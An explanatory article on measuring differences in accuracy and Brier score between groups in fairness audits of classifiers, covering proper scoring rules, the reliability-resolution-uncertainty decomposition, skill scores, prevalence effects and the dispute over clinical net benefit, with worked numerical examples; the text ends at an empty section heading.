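# Measuring gaps in accuracy and Brier score between groups

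## Group risk, accuracy, the Brier score and the gap between groups

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a borrower will repay. Computers usually fit these rules to past records, and many classifiers first estimate a probability, then use it to choose a category. Hospitals, lenders and courts apply classifiers to people. A classifier may be right more often, or give better probabilities, for one group than for another, where groups are defined by sex, age, ethnicity or some combination of these. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different people, use the size of that difference as one test of whether a system serves everyone equally well.

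To measure the gap between two groups, an analyst chooses a penalty for bad predictions, averages it within each group and subtracts one average from the other. With more than two groups, the analyst must also choose how to reduce the averages to a single figure. Each choice changes the result, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

### Probabilities, thresholds and categories

One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined its results for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The prevalence, which is the share of a group that has the outcome, was 49%. (The journal version of their guidance came out in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence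 models*.)

A doctor needs a threshold to act on a probability. A woman whose probability is at or above it counts as high risk and has more extensive surgery. The usual recommendation for ADNEX is 10%. This is deliberately low because missing a cancer does far more harm than operating on a benign tumour. It means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for every malignant tumour that gets the right one. At 10%, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk category, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and 316 in the low-risk category, of whom 296 had a benign one.

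Several measures can be calculated from those four numbers. Accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly, (414 + 296) / 894, or 79%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, 296 of 460, or 64%.

Other measures assess the probabilities before anyone applies a threshold. The glossary of the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, defines calibration as agreement between observed outcomes and the model's estimates. ADNEX was imperfectly calibrated, since 23% more women had a malignant tumour than its probabilities implied. Discrimination, which here does not mean unfair treatment, is how well the probabilities separate people with the outcome from people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver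 operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank people. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for surgery.

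Class imbalance means that the outcomes differ in frequency, and it matters when they differ a lot. If 5% of patients die, a rule that predicts survival for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die.

### Group risk

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction was for one person. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the category was right and 1 if it was wrong. Group risk is the average loss over the members of a group. For a classifier h, features X, outcome Y and group a:

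R_a(h) = E[ loss(Y, h(X)) | group = a ]

The E stands for an expected value over everybody who might belong to the group. In practice analysts have a sample and take the plain average over its members. With the zero-one loss, that average is the share of people the classifier got wrong, so

accuracy in group a = 1 − R_a

and a difference in accuracy between two groups has the same size as the difference in their zero-one risks.

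"Risk" here has its statistical learning meaning, the expected loss of a fixed prediction rule. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, distinguish this from the decision-theoretic meaning, the expected loss of a whole statistical procedure over repeated draws of data. In medicine, risk means the chance that a patient will fall ill. A classifier can predict very low risks of disease for the members of a group and still have a high group risk if those predictions are wrong.

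### The Brier score and its two scales

Accuracy ignores how confident a forecast was. The Brier score does not. For n people with predicted probabilities p and outcomes y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The average score within a group is a group risk with squared error as the loss.

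That is the binary form. The other convention sums the squared differences over all classes, so it also works for problems with three or more outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 2 because a forecaster who puts 100% on the wrong class is off by 1 on that class and by 1 on the right one. With two classes, the forecast for "no" is 1 − p and its outcome is 1 − y, so the errors on "yes" and "no" are the same size, and the sum is 2(p − y)², twice the binary form.

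The documentation of *brier_score_loss*, a function in the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, includes an example in which forecasts of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for outcomes 0, 1, 1 and 0, score 0.0375 in the binary form and 0.075 when summed over both classes. By default, the function halves the summed score for two classes but not for more than two. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, sum over classes whatever their number, and their earlier paper reports a value of 1.721 for one type of skin lesion, which is possible only in the summed form. A Brier gap of 0.10 in the summed form is a gap of 0.05 in the binary form, so comparing gaps from two publications requires checking their formulas first.

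### Honest probabilities

Statisticians like the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition: a rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

The proof for the Brier score is short. Say the true probability of the event is q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

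q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the forecaster's stated probability does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected score only by honestly stating q, and any other forecast raises it by the square of the difference between p and q. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, calculates that being wrong by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability.

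If q is 30% and the threshold is 50%, forecasters who state 1%, 30% and 49% all end up with the category "no", so each has an expected accuracy of 70%. Their expected Brier scores differ, at 0.294, 0.210 and 0.246. Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy, a zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper, which Van Calster and colleagues call semi-proper.

The problem with accuracy is worse when the threshold is not 50%. At a threshold of 10%, an honest forecast of 30% counts as a "yes", which is right only 30% of the time. A forecaster who lowers the figure to 5% gets a "no", which is right 70% of the time. Accuracy is then improper because it rewards the dishonest forecast. This happens because a low threshold accepts many false alarms in order to catch the real cases, while accuracy counts false alarms and missed cases as equally bad. In real data, when Van Calster and colleagues corrected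 ADNEX's underestimated probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse.

The leftover term q(1 − q) remains even when the forecasts are perfect. Its average over a group is the group's lowest achievable risk, which is the Brier score the best possible predictor would have with the available features. This risk can differ between groups. Gneiting and Raftery warn that forecasters who compare scores from different sets of cases easily confuse how predictable the cases were with how good the forecasts were. The warning applies to any comparison between two groups of people, because each group is a different set of cases.

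For the same reason, a low Brier score does not prove good calibration, though Hoessly lists the belief that it does among common misreadings. If everyone in a group has a 1% chance of the outcome and gets a forecast of 5%, the forecasts are five times too high, but the expected score is about 0.012. If everyone in another group has a 50% chance and gets a forecast of 50%, calibration is perfect, but the expected score is 0.25.

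### From group risks to a gap

With two groups, the risk gap is the absolute difference between their group risks, |R_a − R_b|. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) uses this form for medical prediction. It builds on *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which compares group-specific losses under the name "discrimination level". Fallah and colleagues, drawing on welfare economics, later called the same quantity "risk disparity" and used it to describe the choices open to a planner who must serve two groups with one model. They mainly study squared error on continuous outcomes. Squared error on a yes-or-no outcome is the binary Brier score, so their measure extends easily to a Brier gap.

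In a hypothetical example, a classifier estimates the probability that each of 1,000 patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, it gives only two values, 10% and 70%, and the threshold is 50%.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Forecast 10%, not readmitted | 650 | 95 | 20 |
| Forecast 10%, readmitted | 50 | 20 | 10 |
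| Forecast 70%, readmitted | 70 | 25 | 10 |
| Forecast 70%, not readmitted | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Prevalence | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Specificity | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Readmitted among those with forecast 10% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Readmitted among those with forecast 70% | 70% | 71% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Zero-one group risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
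| Brier score, binary form | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.282 |

For group A the Brier score is (650 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 + 70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 800 = 0.085. The classifier does worst in group C on every measure. It is poorly calibrated there, since a third of the patients with a forecast of 10% came back to hospital.

Three groups give three pairwise gaps and ten groups give 45, so a summary becomes useful as the number of groups grows. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected such summaries from papers and software and named them "meta-metrics", because each one is a measure applied to a list of measures. The next table shows most of them, along with worst-group risk, for the invented data. R_k is the risk of group k, K is the number of groups, and M is the plain average of the K group risks.

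| Measure | Formula | Zero-one risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gap, A and B | abs(R_A − R_B) | 0.10 | 0.077 |
| Risk gap, B and C | abs(R_B − R_C) | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Risk gap, A and C | abs(R_A − R_C) | 0.30 | 0.197 |
| Max-min gap | max R_k − min R_k | 0.30 | 0.197 |
| Max-min ratio | max R_k / min R_k | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Worst-group risk | max R_k | 0.40 | 0.282 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max abs(R_k − M) | 0.167 | 0.106 |
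| Mean absolute deviation | (1/K) Σ abs(R_k − M) | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Variance across groups | Σ (R_k − M)² / (K − 1) | 0.0233 | 0.0099 |

The ratio between groups depends on whether it is computed from error or accuracy. Group C has four times the error rate of group A, but group A has only 1.5 times the accuracy of group C. Both ratios describe the same 30-point gap, so an author can make it look larger or smaller by choosing which one to report. Differences avoid this problem, but they depend on the Brier convention. In the summed form, the max-min gap would be 0.394 instead of 0.197 and the variance would be four times as large, while the ratio would stay at 3.3.

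The max-min gap depends only on the two extreme groups. Group B's accuracy could be anywhere between 60% and 90% without changing the gap. The mean absolute deviation and the variance take every group into account but are harder to picture. Lum and colleagues had not seen the variance used for this purpose and proposed it partly because the usual summaries tend to be too high when groups are small, and the variance is easier to correct.

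Worst-group risk measures how badly off the worst-served group is, regardless of how much better the other groups do. Martinez and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that, with two groups, the classifier with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group risk, provided we consider only classifiers that cannot improve one group without harming another. With three groups, the two criteria can favor different classifiers. Suppose a second classifier had zero-one risks of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.42 in groups A, B and C. Its max-min gap is 0.27, smaller than the first classifier's 0.30, but its risk is higher for groups A and C and lower only for B. Readers cannot see this if they are given the gap without the group risks.

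### Two kinds of average

The overall accuracy in the invented case is 870 correct out of 1,000, or 87%. This is the sample mean, which weights every person equally. The group mean weights every group equally and is (90 + 80 + 60) / 3, or 77%. For the Brier score, the sample mean is 0.106 and the group mean is 0.176. Group C has 5% of the patients but a third of the weight in the group mean, so a model that performs badly on a small group can still have a good sample mean.

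The difference can be much larger. In 2019, Martinez and colleagues reported a sample mean of 89.5% and a group mean of 61.8% for a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and was trained without any adjustment. Unusually, they divided patients by whether they had died as well as by age and race, so four of the eight groups contained only patients who died, who made up about 11% of the sample. Accuracy among people who died is the model's sensitivity, and much of the difference between the averages comes from the rarity of death. It helps to check whether the outcome is part of the definition of a group before comparing such figures with others.

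### What equality goes by

A gap of zero is called parity. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) defines accuracy parity as equal error rates in two groups, P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 1), where Ŷ is the predicted category and S the group. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) offer both "accuracy parity" and "Brier score parity" in the R package *Fairmetrics*, each as a difference and as a ratio with a confidence interval. They describe Brier score parity as a check on differences in calibration, but this is too narrow, as the example of two groups with forecasts of 5% and 50% showed. A nonzero gap is called a "disparity", "discrepancy" or "discrimination gap", and the requirement that the loss be equal across groups is called "equalized loss".

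Equal accuracy is a weak guarantee because groups with the same accuracy can have different kinds of errors. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a constructed example in which three groups of patients all have an accuracy of 85%. The errors in one group are needless referrals, and those in another are life-threatening misdiagnoses.

The demonstration that comes with the R package includes a milder case from real records. Smith and colleagues trained a model on 700 hospital patients with respiratory failure to predict death within 28 days and tested it on the remaining 1,076. Accuracy was 87% for women and 88% for men, with a 95% interval for the difference from −5 to +3 points. The Brier scores were 0.09 and 0.08, and the interval for their difference also included zero. Neither measure showed any sign of a gap, but at the same threshold the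 model missed 38% of deaths among women and 62% among men.

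## Mathematical results on what an accuracy gap and a Brier gap contain

Accuracy and the Brier score both depend on who is in the group as well as on how good the classifier is. People most often overlook the effect of prevalence. Two groups can have a large gap on either measure when the classifier works equally well in both, and no gap when it works much worse in one.

### Prevalence in an accuracy gap

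Accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence π determines how many people each rate applies to:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

A classifier might have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% in each of two groups, where 5% of the first group and 30% of the second have the outcome. Its accuracy would be 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 92.75% in the first group and 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 81.5% in the second. Accuracy would differ by 11.25 percentage points even though the classifier detects the same share of cases and has the same false positive rate in both groups.

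If a classifier has the same sensitivity in both groups and the same specificity in both groups, the accuracy gap is the difference in prevalence multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and specificity, here 0.25 × 0.45. The gap is zero if sensitivity equals specificity.

A difference in prevalence can also hide a gap in sensitivity. If the sensitivity in the second group were 87.5% instead of 50%, its accuracy would be 0.30 × 0.875 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 92.75%, the same as in the first group. The accuracy gap would be zero, even though the classifier would miss half the cases in the first group and an eighth of them in the second.

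Any accuracy gap splits exactly into three parts:

gap = (π_a − π_b) × (mean sensitivity − mean specificity) + mean π × (sensitivity_a − sensitivity_b) + (1 − mean π) × (specificity_a − specificity_b)

Each mean is the plain average of the two groups' values. In the invented readmission data, groups A and C had accuracies of 90% and 60%. Prevalence accounts for 7 points of the 30-point gap, sensitivity for 2 and specificity for 21, so most of the gap comes from false alarms in group C.

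This arithmetic treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed while prevalence changes, which is not always realistic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation where this assumption holds. The disease produces the features that the model uses and looks the same in every population, so only the number of sick people varies. If one group instead has more of a cause of the disease, such as smoking, its forecasts shift upward, and a larger share of both its sick and its healthy members exceeds the threshold. The three-part split still adds up, but the sensitivity and specificity terms then include some of the effect of prevalence. Flores and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy directly between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

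### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard split of the Brier score in 1973. His derivation was long, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) needs only a few lines. Put everyone who received the same forecast p_k into one bin. Let w_k be the share of people in that bin, q_k the share of them who turned out to have the outcome, and π the prevalence in the whole group. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper also works inside a bin, where the average score is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). Adding up the bins gives

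Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The second sum equals π − Σ w_k q_k², because the bin frequencies average out to the prevalence. For the same reason, Σ w_k (q_k − π)² equals Σ w_k q_k² − π². Substituting one into the other gives

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcome rates in their bins. The second term, resolution, lowers the score. It measures how far the bins' outcome rates spread around the prevalence, which is a form of discrimination. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the prevalence. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gets the same result from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcome into the part that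 the forecasts explain (resolution) and the part that they leave unexplained.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets the terms more practically, by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts for the same people: the original forecasts, a recalibrated set in which q_k replaces p_k, and a set that gives everybody the prevalence. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the original score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

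A Brier gap is therefore the sum of three differences:

Brier gap = (reliability_a − reliability_b) − (resolution_a − resolution_b) + (uncertainty_a − uncertainty_b)

Here is the split for the readmission example.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0007 | 0.0042 | 0.0487 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0432 | 0.0522 | 0.0067 |
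| Uncertainty | 0.1275 | 0.2100 | 0.2400 |
| Brier score | 0.0850 | 0.1620 | 0.2820 |
| Resolution / uncertainty | 34% | 25% | 3% |

Group B's Brier score is 0.077 higher than group A's. The difference in uncertainty is 0.0825, more than the whole gap. Calibration is slightly worse in group B, and resolution is slightly better. Group C's score is 0.197 higher than group A's, with 0.1125 coming from uncertainty, 0.048 from worse calibration and 0.037 from lower resolution. A reader who saw only the two gaps would know that C is worse off than B, but not that the model has a serious fault in C and only a modest one in B.

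Subtracting the uncertainty term from the Brier score leaves a remainder that still depends on prevalence. The Brier score of recalibrated forecasts is uncertainty minus resolution, and it cannot be negative, so resolution cannot exceed uncertainty. Resolution is therefore at most 0.0475 in a group with a prevalence of 5%, but it can reach 0.21 in a group with a prevalence of 30%. This is how group B has a higher resolution than group A in the table even though the forecasts explain a smaller share of the uncertainty in group B.

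Resolution also doesn't depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that forecasts 0% for everybody who has the outcome and 100% for everybody who doesn't. It has the highest possible resolution because its forecasts separate the two kinds of people perfectly. Its error appears only in the reliability term, which is 1.

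The split is exact only when the forecasts take a limited number of values. Most models give nearly everyone a different probability, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins and use the average in each bin. Siegert points out that this splits the score of a slightly different set of forecasts, so the terms don't quite add up to the original score. Taking the three differences between scores directly avoids the problem, but the analyst still has to choose how to recalibrate. With too many bins, each holds only a person or two, q_k is close to 0 or 1, and almost any model seems to have excellent resolution. In small groups, this happens with fewer bins. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) also notes that all three terms are estimated from data, so they have sampling error.

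### How a forecast with no information scores

Suppose a model predicts the group's prevalence, π, for everyone in a group. Its reliability and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score is π(1 − π). This is 0.0475 in the group with 5% prevalence and 0.21 in the group with 30% prevalence. The Brier gap is therefore 0.16, even though the model doesn't distinguish between individuals in either group.

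At a prevalence of 2%, the same empty forecast scores 0.0196. An auditor could mistake this for near-perfect prediction, although the forecast does not distinguish people who will have the outcome from those who won't. Suppose that in a second group half the people have the outcome and the model scores 0.10. That is 60% below the 0.25 an empty forecast would score there, which is good by most standards. Yet the Brier gap is 0.08 in favor of the first group, where the forecast is empty. Accuracy has the same weakness when outcomes are rare.

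Hoessly measured how strong this effect can be in a realistic setting. He fitted models of osteoporosis and smoking to a US national health survey, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. He then treated the fitted probabilities as the truth and simulated outcomes from them, so he knew what a perfect forecast would be. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone scored far better, at 0.064, because osteoporosis was rarer.

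Equal prevalence does not solve the problem, because the true risks can still have different spreads. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the risks varied evenly between 0% and 100%, and in another they clustered around 50%. Half the people had the outcome in both, but noisy forecasts in the first got a better Brier score (0.179) than forecasts equal to the true risks in the second (about 0.20). The lowest achievable expected Brier score differs between the two simulations, and adjusting for prevalence cannot remove that difference.

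### The Brier skill score

Meteorologists compare places with different weather, so they met this problem long before researchers in algorithmic fairness did. Their usual answer is the Brier skill score, which measures a forecast against a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the reference)

If the reference is the group's own prevalence, the denominator is the uncertainty term and the formula becomes (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. A forecast that gives everyone the prevalence then has a skill of 0, whether the prevalence is 2% or 50%, and one that is certain and always right has a skill of 1. In the readmission example, the skill is 0.33 in group A, 0.23 in group B and −0.18 in group C. The negative skill means that doctors would get better probabilities in group C by ignoring the model and giving every patient 40%, which was not obvious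 from the raw Brier score of 0.282.

Each group needs its own reference. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate this with an imaginary planet that has two small islands. Forecasters there can't predict the weather, so they draw at random from their own island's usual temperatures, and their skill should be zero. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island and used the pooled average as the reference, the reported skill was positive, and it rose as the islands' climates grew further apart. This happened because the forecasts reflected the difference in temperature between the islands, while the pooled average did not.

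The same thing happens with groups of people. If two equally large groups have prevalences of 5% and 30%, and each person's prediction is their group's prevalence, the average Brier score is 0.129. A reference that gives everybody the pooled prevalence of 17.5% scores 0.144, so the skill appears to be 11%. The skill is zero in both groups when measured against each group's own prevalence. Pooling groups in this way also raises the AUROC, so analysts need to calculate that separately for each group too.

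The skill score sets the zero point correctly, but several problems remain:

- The top of the scale is out of reach, and by a different amount in each group. Perfect probabilities in Hoessly's simulations would have a skill of only about 0.17 for osteoporosis and 0.13 for smoking. A gap in skill can therefore still come from a difference in lowest achievable risk.
- Calibration and discrimination remain mixed. A model with good resolution and poor calibration can have the same skill as a mediocre model that is perfectly calibrated.
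- Dividing by a reference calculated from the same outcomes means that honest forecasts no longer have exactly the best expected score, although this effect fades in large samples. The difficulty goes deeper than one formula. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved for a wide class of measures that a score cannot be both proper and equitable, where equitable means that all forecasts without information get the same expected score.

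Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast people would use if the model were unavailable, and that the plain average is often too easy to beat. In his example of 27 years of summer temperature forecasts, scored with a relative of the Brier score for continuous outcomes, replacing the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous summer cut the resolution term from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. A hospital that already has a simple risk chart could use it as the reference in each group. The skill score would then measure how much the new model improves on the chart for each group, which may be what the hospital wants to know.

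### When the two measures rank groups in opposite order

So far, differences in prevalence have made both accuracy and the Brier score better for the same group. But even when prevalence is equal, one group can have the better accuracy while the other has the better Brier score.

A model can have higher accuracy in one group but a better Brier score in another. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have the outcome. In group A, the model gives 0.55 to everyone who has it and 0.45 to everyone who doesn't. At a threshold of 50%, its accuracy is 100%, but every forecast is off by 0.45, so its Brier score is 0.45² = 0.2025. In group B, the model gives everyone 0.95 or 0.05 and is correct for 90% of people at the same threshold. Its Brier score there is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925. The model's accuracy is therefore 10 percentage points higher in group A, but its Brier score is worse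 there by 0.11.

If the errors in group B fall equally on people with and without the outcome, the three-part split shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Reliability | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.2025 | 0.0925 |

The model separates people perfectly in group A, but its probabilities are much too close to 0.5. In group B it is well calibrated but separates people imperfectly. Zhu and Ebert note that a forecaster can in principle always correct reliability statistically, while no such correction improves resolution. Mapping 0.55 to 1 and 0.45 to 0 would reduce group A's Brier score to zero, whereas the best recalibration of group B would leave its score at 0.09. Group A's forecasts are therefore worse now but would be better after recalibration, provided there are enough past cases from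 group A to work out the correction.

### One threshold or all of them

The disagreement has another explanation, which comes from asking what people do with the probabilities. Someone who acts at a threshold c accepts that missing a case is (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm, as in the nine-to-one trade at ADNEX's threshold of 10%. So give each false alarm a cost of c and each missed case a cost of 1 − c, and average over the group:

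L(c) = c × (share of the group who are false alarms) + (1 − c) × (share who are missed cases)

At c = 50%, each error of either kind has a loss of one half. L(50%) is therefore half the error rate, so accuracy at that threshold is 1 − 2L(50%).

The Brier score takes in every threshold. Consider a person who has the outcome and a forecast of p. The model misses this person at every threshold above p, and adding up the costs 1 − c from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. A person without the outcome is a false alarm at every threshold up to p, and adding up the costs c from 0 to p gives p²/2. In both cases the total is half the squared error. Averaging over the group gives

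Brier score = 2 × (average of L(c) over all thresholds from 0 to 1)

Statisticians call this the Schervish representation, after Mark Schervish, who showed in 1989 that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of such costs. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives the formula with the factor of 2. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits it, which doesn't affect any ranking but will confuse anyone who checks the numbers.

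In the last example, accuracy depends on the one range of thresholds where group A does very well. At a threshold of 30%, however, everyone in group A is above the threshold, half of them are false alarms, and L is 0.15. In group B, L is 0.05 at every threshold between 5% and 95%. Group A has the lower L from 45% to 55% and in two narrow strips near the ends, and group B has the lower L from 10% to 45% and from 55% to 90%. The Brier score favors group B because it gives all of these thresholds equal weight.

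The formula for L(c) also shows why both measures depend on prevalence. The share of missed cases is the prevalence π times the miss rate, and the share of false alarms is (1 − π) times the false alarm rate. Prevalence therefore affects the cost at every threshold, and averaging over thresholds doesn't remove this effect.

Researchers mostly choose the single threshold. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, a general machine-learning conference and one on fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% reported the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. Accuracy makes sense if a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm, which is rare in medicine and in courts.

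### The dispute over clinical use

Averaging over all thresholds is a drawback of the Brier score, because nobody uses all of them. The best-known criticism of the score, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017), is based on this problem.

Their main example is a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is a fairly benign operation, while missing the spread means that the cancer comes back. A sensible threshold is therefore low, perhaps 5%. They compare tests and models by net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives at an exchange rate set by the threshold:

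net benefit = π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × c/(1 − c)

Their printed formula leaves out the prevalence weights, but their numbers include them. For the two yes-or-no tests, they calculated the Brier score in two ways. The first treats a test result as a forecast of 0% or 100%. The second, shown in brackets below, uses the actual frequency of disease among people with that result as the forecast.

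| Test, model or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.8000 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0 |
| Specific test (sensitivity 50%, specificity 95%) | 0.1400 (0.1169) | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Sensitive test (sensitivity 95%, specificity 50%) | 0.4100 (0.1386) | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
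| Model that overestimates risk | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.1760 | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |

The specific test has a better Brier score than the sensitive one by either calculation, though it misses half the patients whose cancer has spread. The model that underestimates risk also scores better than the one that overestimates it, even though overestimating is preferable when missed cases do the most harm. Assel and colleagues found a real example in research on the Zika virus. A test that caught 81% of infections with a specificity of 58% had a much worse Brier score than one that caught 29% with a specificity of 97%.

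The Schervish representation explains the result for the two tests. If a test result counts as a probability of 0% or 100%, the sensitive test does better at thresholds below 20%, the two tie at 20%, and the specific test does better above 20%. The specific test therefore does better at four fifths of the thresholds in the average, and no surgeon would use most of those thresholds for this decision.

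Which test has the better Brier score also depends on prevalence. When a test result is treated as a prediction of 0% or 100%, the Brier score equals the error rate, and the sensitive test makes fewer errors when prevalence is above 50%. An auditor who used the Brier score to choose between these tests for groups with prevalences of 20% and 60% would pick a different test for each group, even if a missed case did the same harm in both.

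The table's result for treating everybody is weaker evidence than its comparison of the two tests. Treating everybody gets a terrible Brier score because the policy is scored as a forecast of 100% for each patient. A doctor with a threshold of 5% would also treat everybody if each patient's forecast were 20%, which gives the same net benefit and a Brier score of 0.16. In the comparison of the two tests, the specific test still has the better Brier score when the results are converted to calibrated probabilities.

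Assel and colleagues say they object only to using the Brier score to decide which test or model doctors should adopt, and they have used it themselves when developing models. Hoessly's reply makes a similar distinction. The Brier score measures how close the probabilities are to the true ones, and net benefit can then be used to assess whether they help a doctor. Net benefit is not strictly proper, so it can't replace the Brier score for the first question. Van Calster and colleagues take a similar view in their review of 32 measures, which asks of each whether it is proper and whether it clearly measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions.

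Hoessly concedes that squared error can give counterintuitive results. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has a lower, and therefore better, expected score (0.10) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). Many doctors would prefer the 25% forecast because it at least indicates some risk.

The ordinary Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so Zhu and colleagues let the analyst put more weight on the plausible ones, using a smooth curve that might peak at 20%. In a simulation, they compared two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUROC of 0.831 and the same ordinary Brier score. With more weight on low thresholds, the first model scored 0.096 and the second scored 0.073, which is better. The second model also had the higher net benefit at a threshold of 30%. They then made the second model's calibration worse without moving anyone across that threshold. Its net benefit didn't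 change, but its weighted score worsened to 0.076. This is a good argument for the weighted score, which takes the consequences of errors into account and still detects miscalibrated probabilities.

Flores and colleagues prefer a simpler weighting that counts all thresholds within a chosen range equally and ignores the rest. When they repeated the comparisons of Assel and colleagues, this bounded Brier score gave rankings close to those of net benefit at 5%. They also tried it on breast cancer prevention, where the risk at which experts recommend starting tamoxifen varies from 1.66% to 3%. Of the four models they tested, one had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best bounded score for that range. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because errors that stay outside the range don't affect it.

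These repairs address the objection about clinical value, but they don't make scores comparable between groups. At every threshold, L(c) includes the prevalence, so a weighted or bounded average of it does too, and a group with a rarer outcome will still tend to have a lower score. Zhu and colleagues offer a scaled version that divides the score by a weighted uncertainty term and has much the same strengths and limits as the skill score.

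### Separate measures of calibration and discrimination

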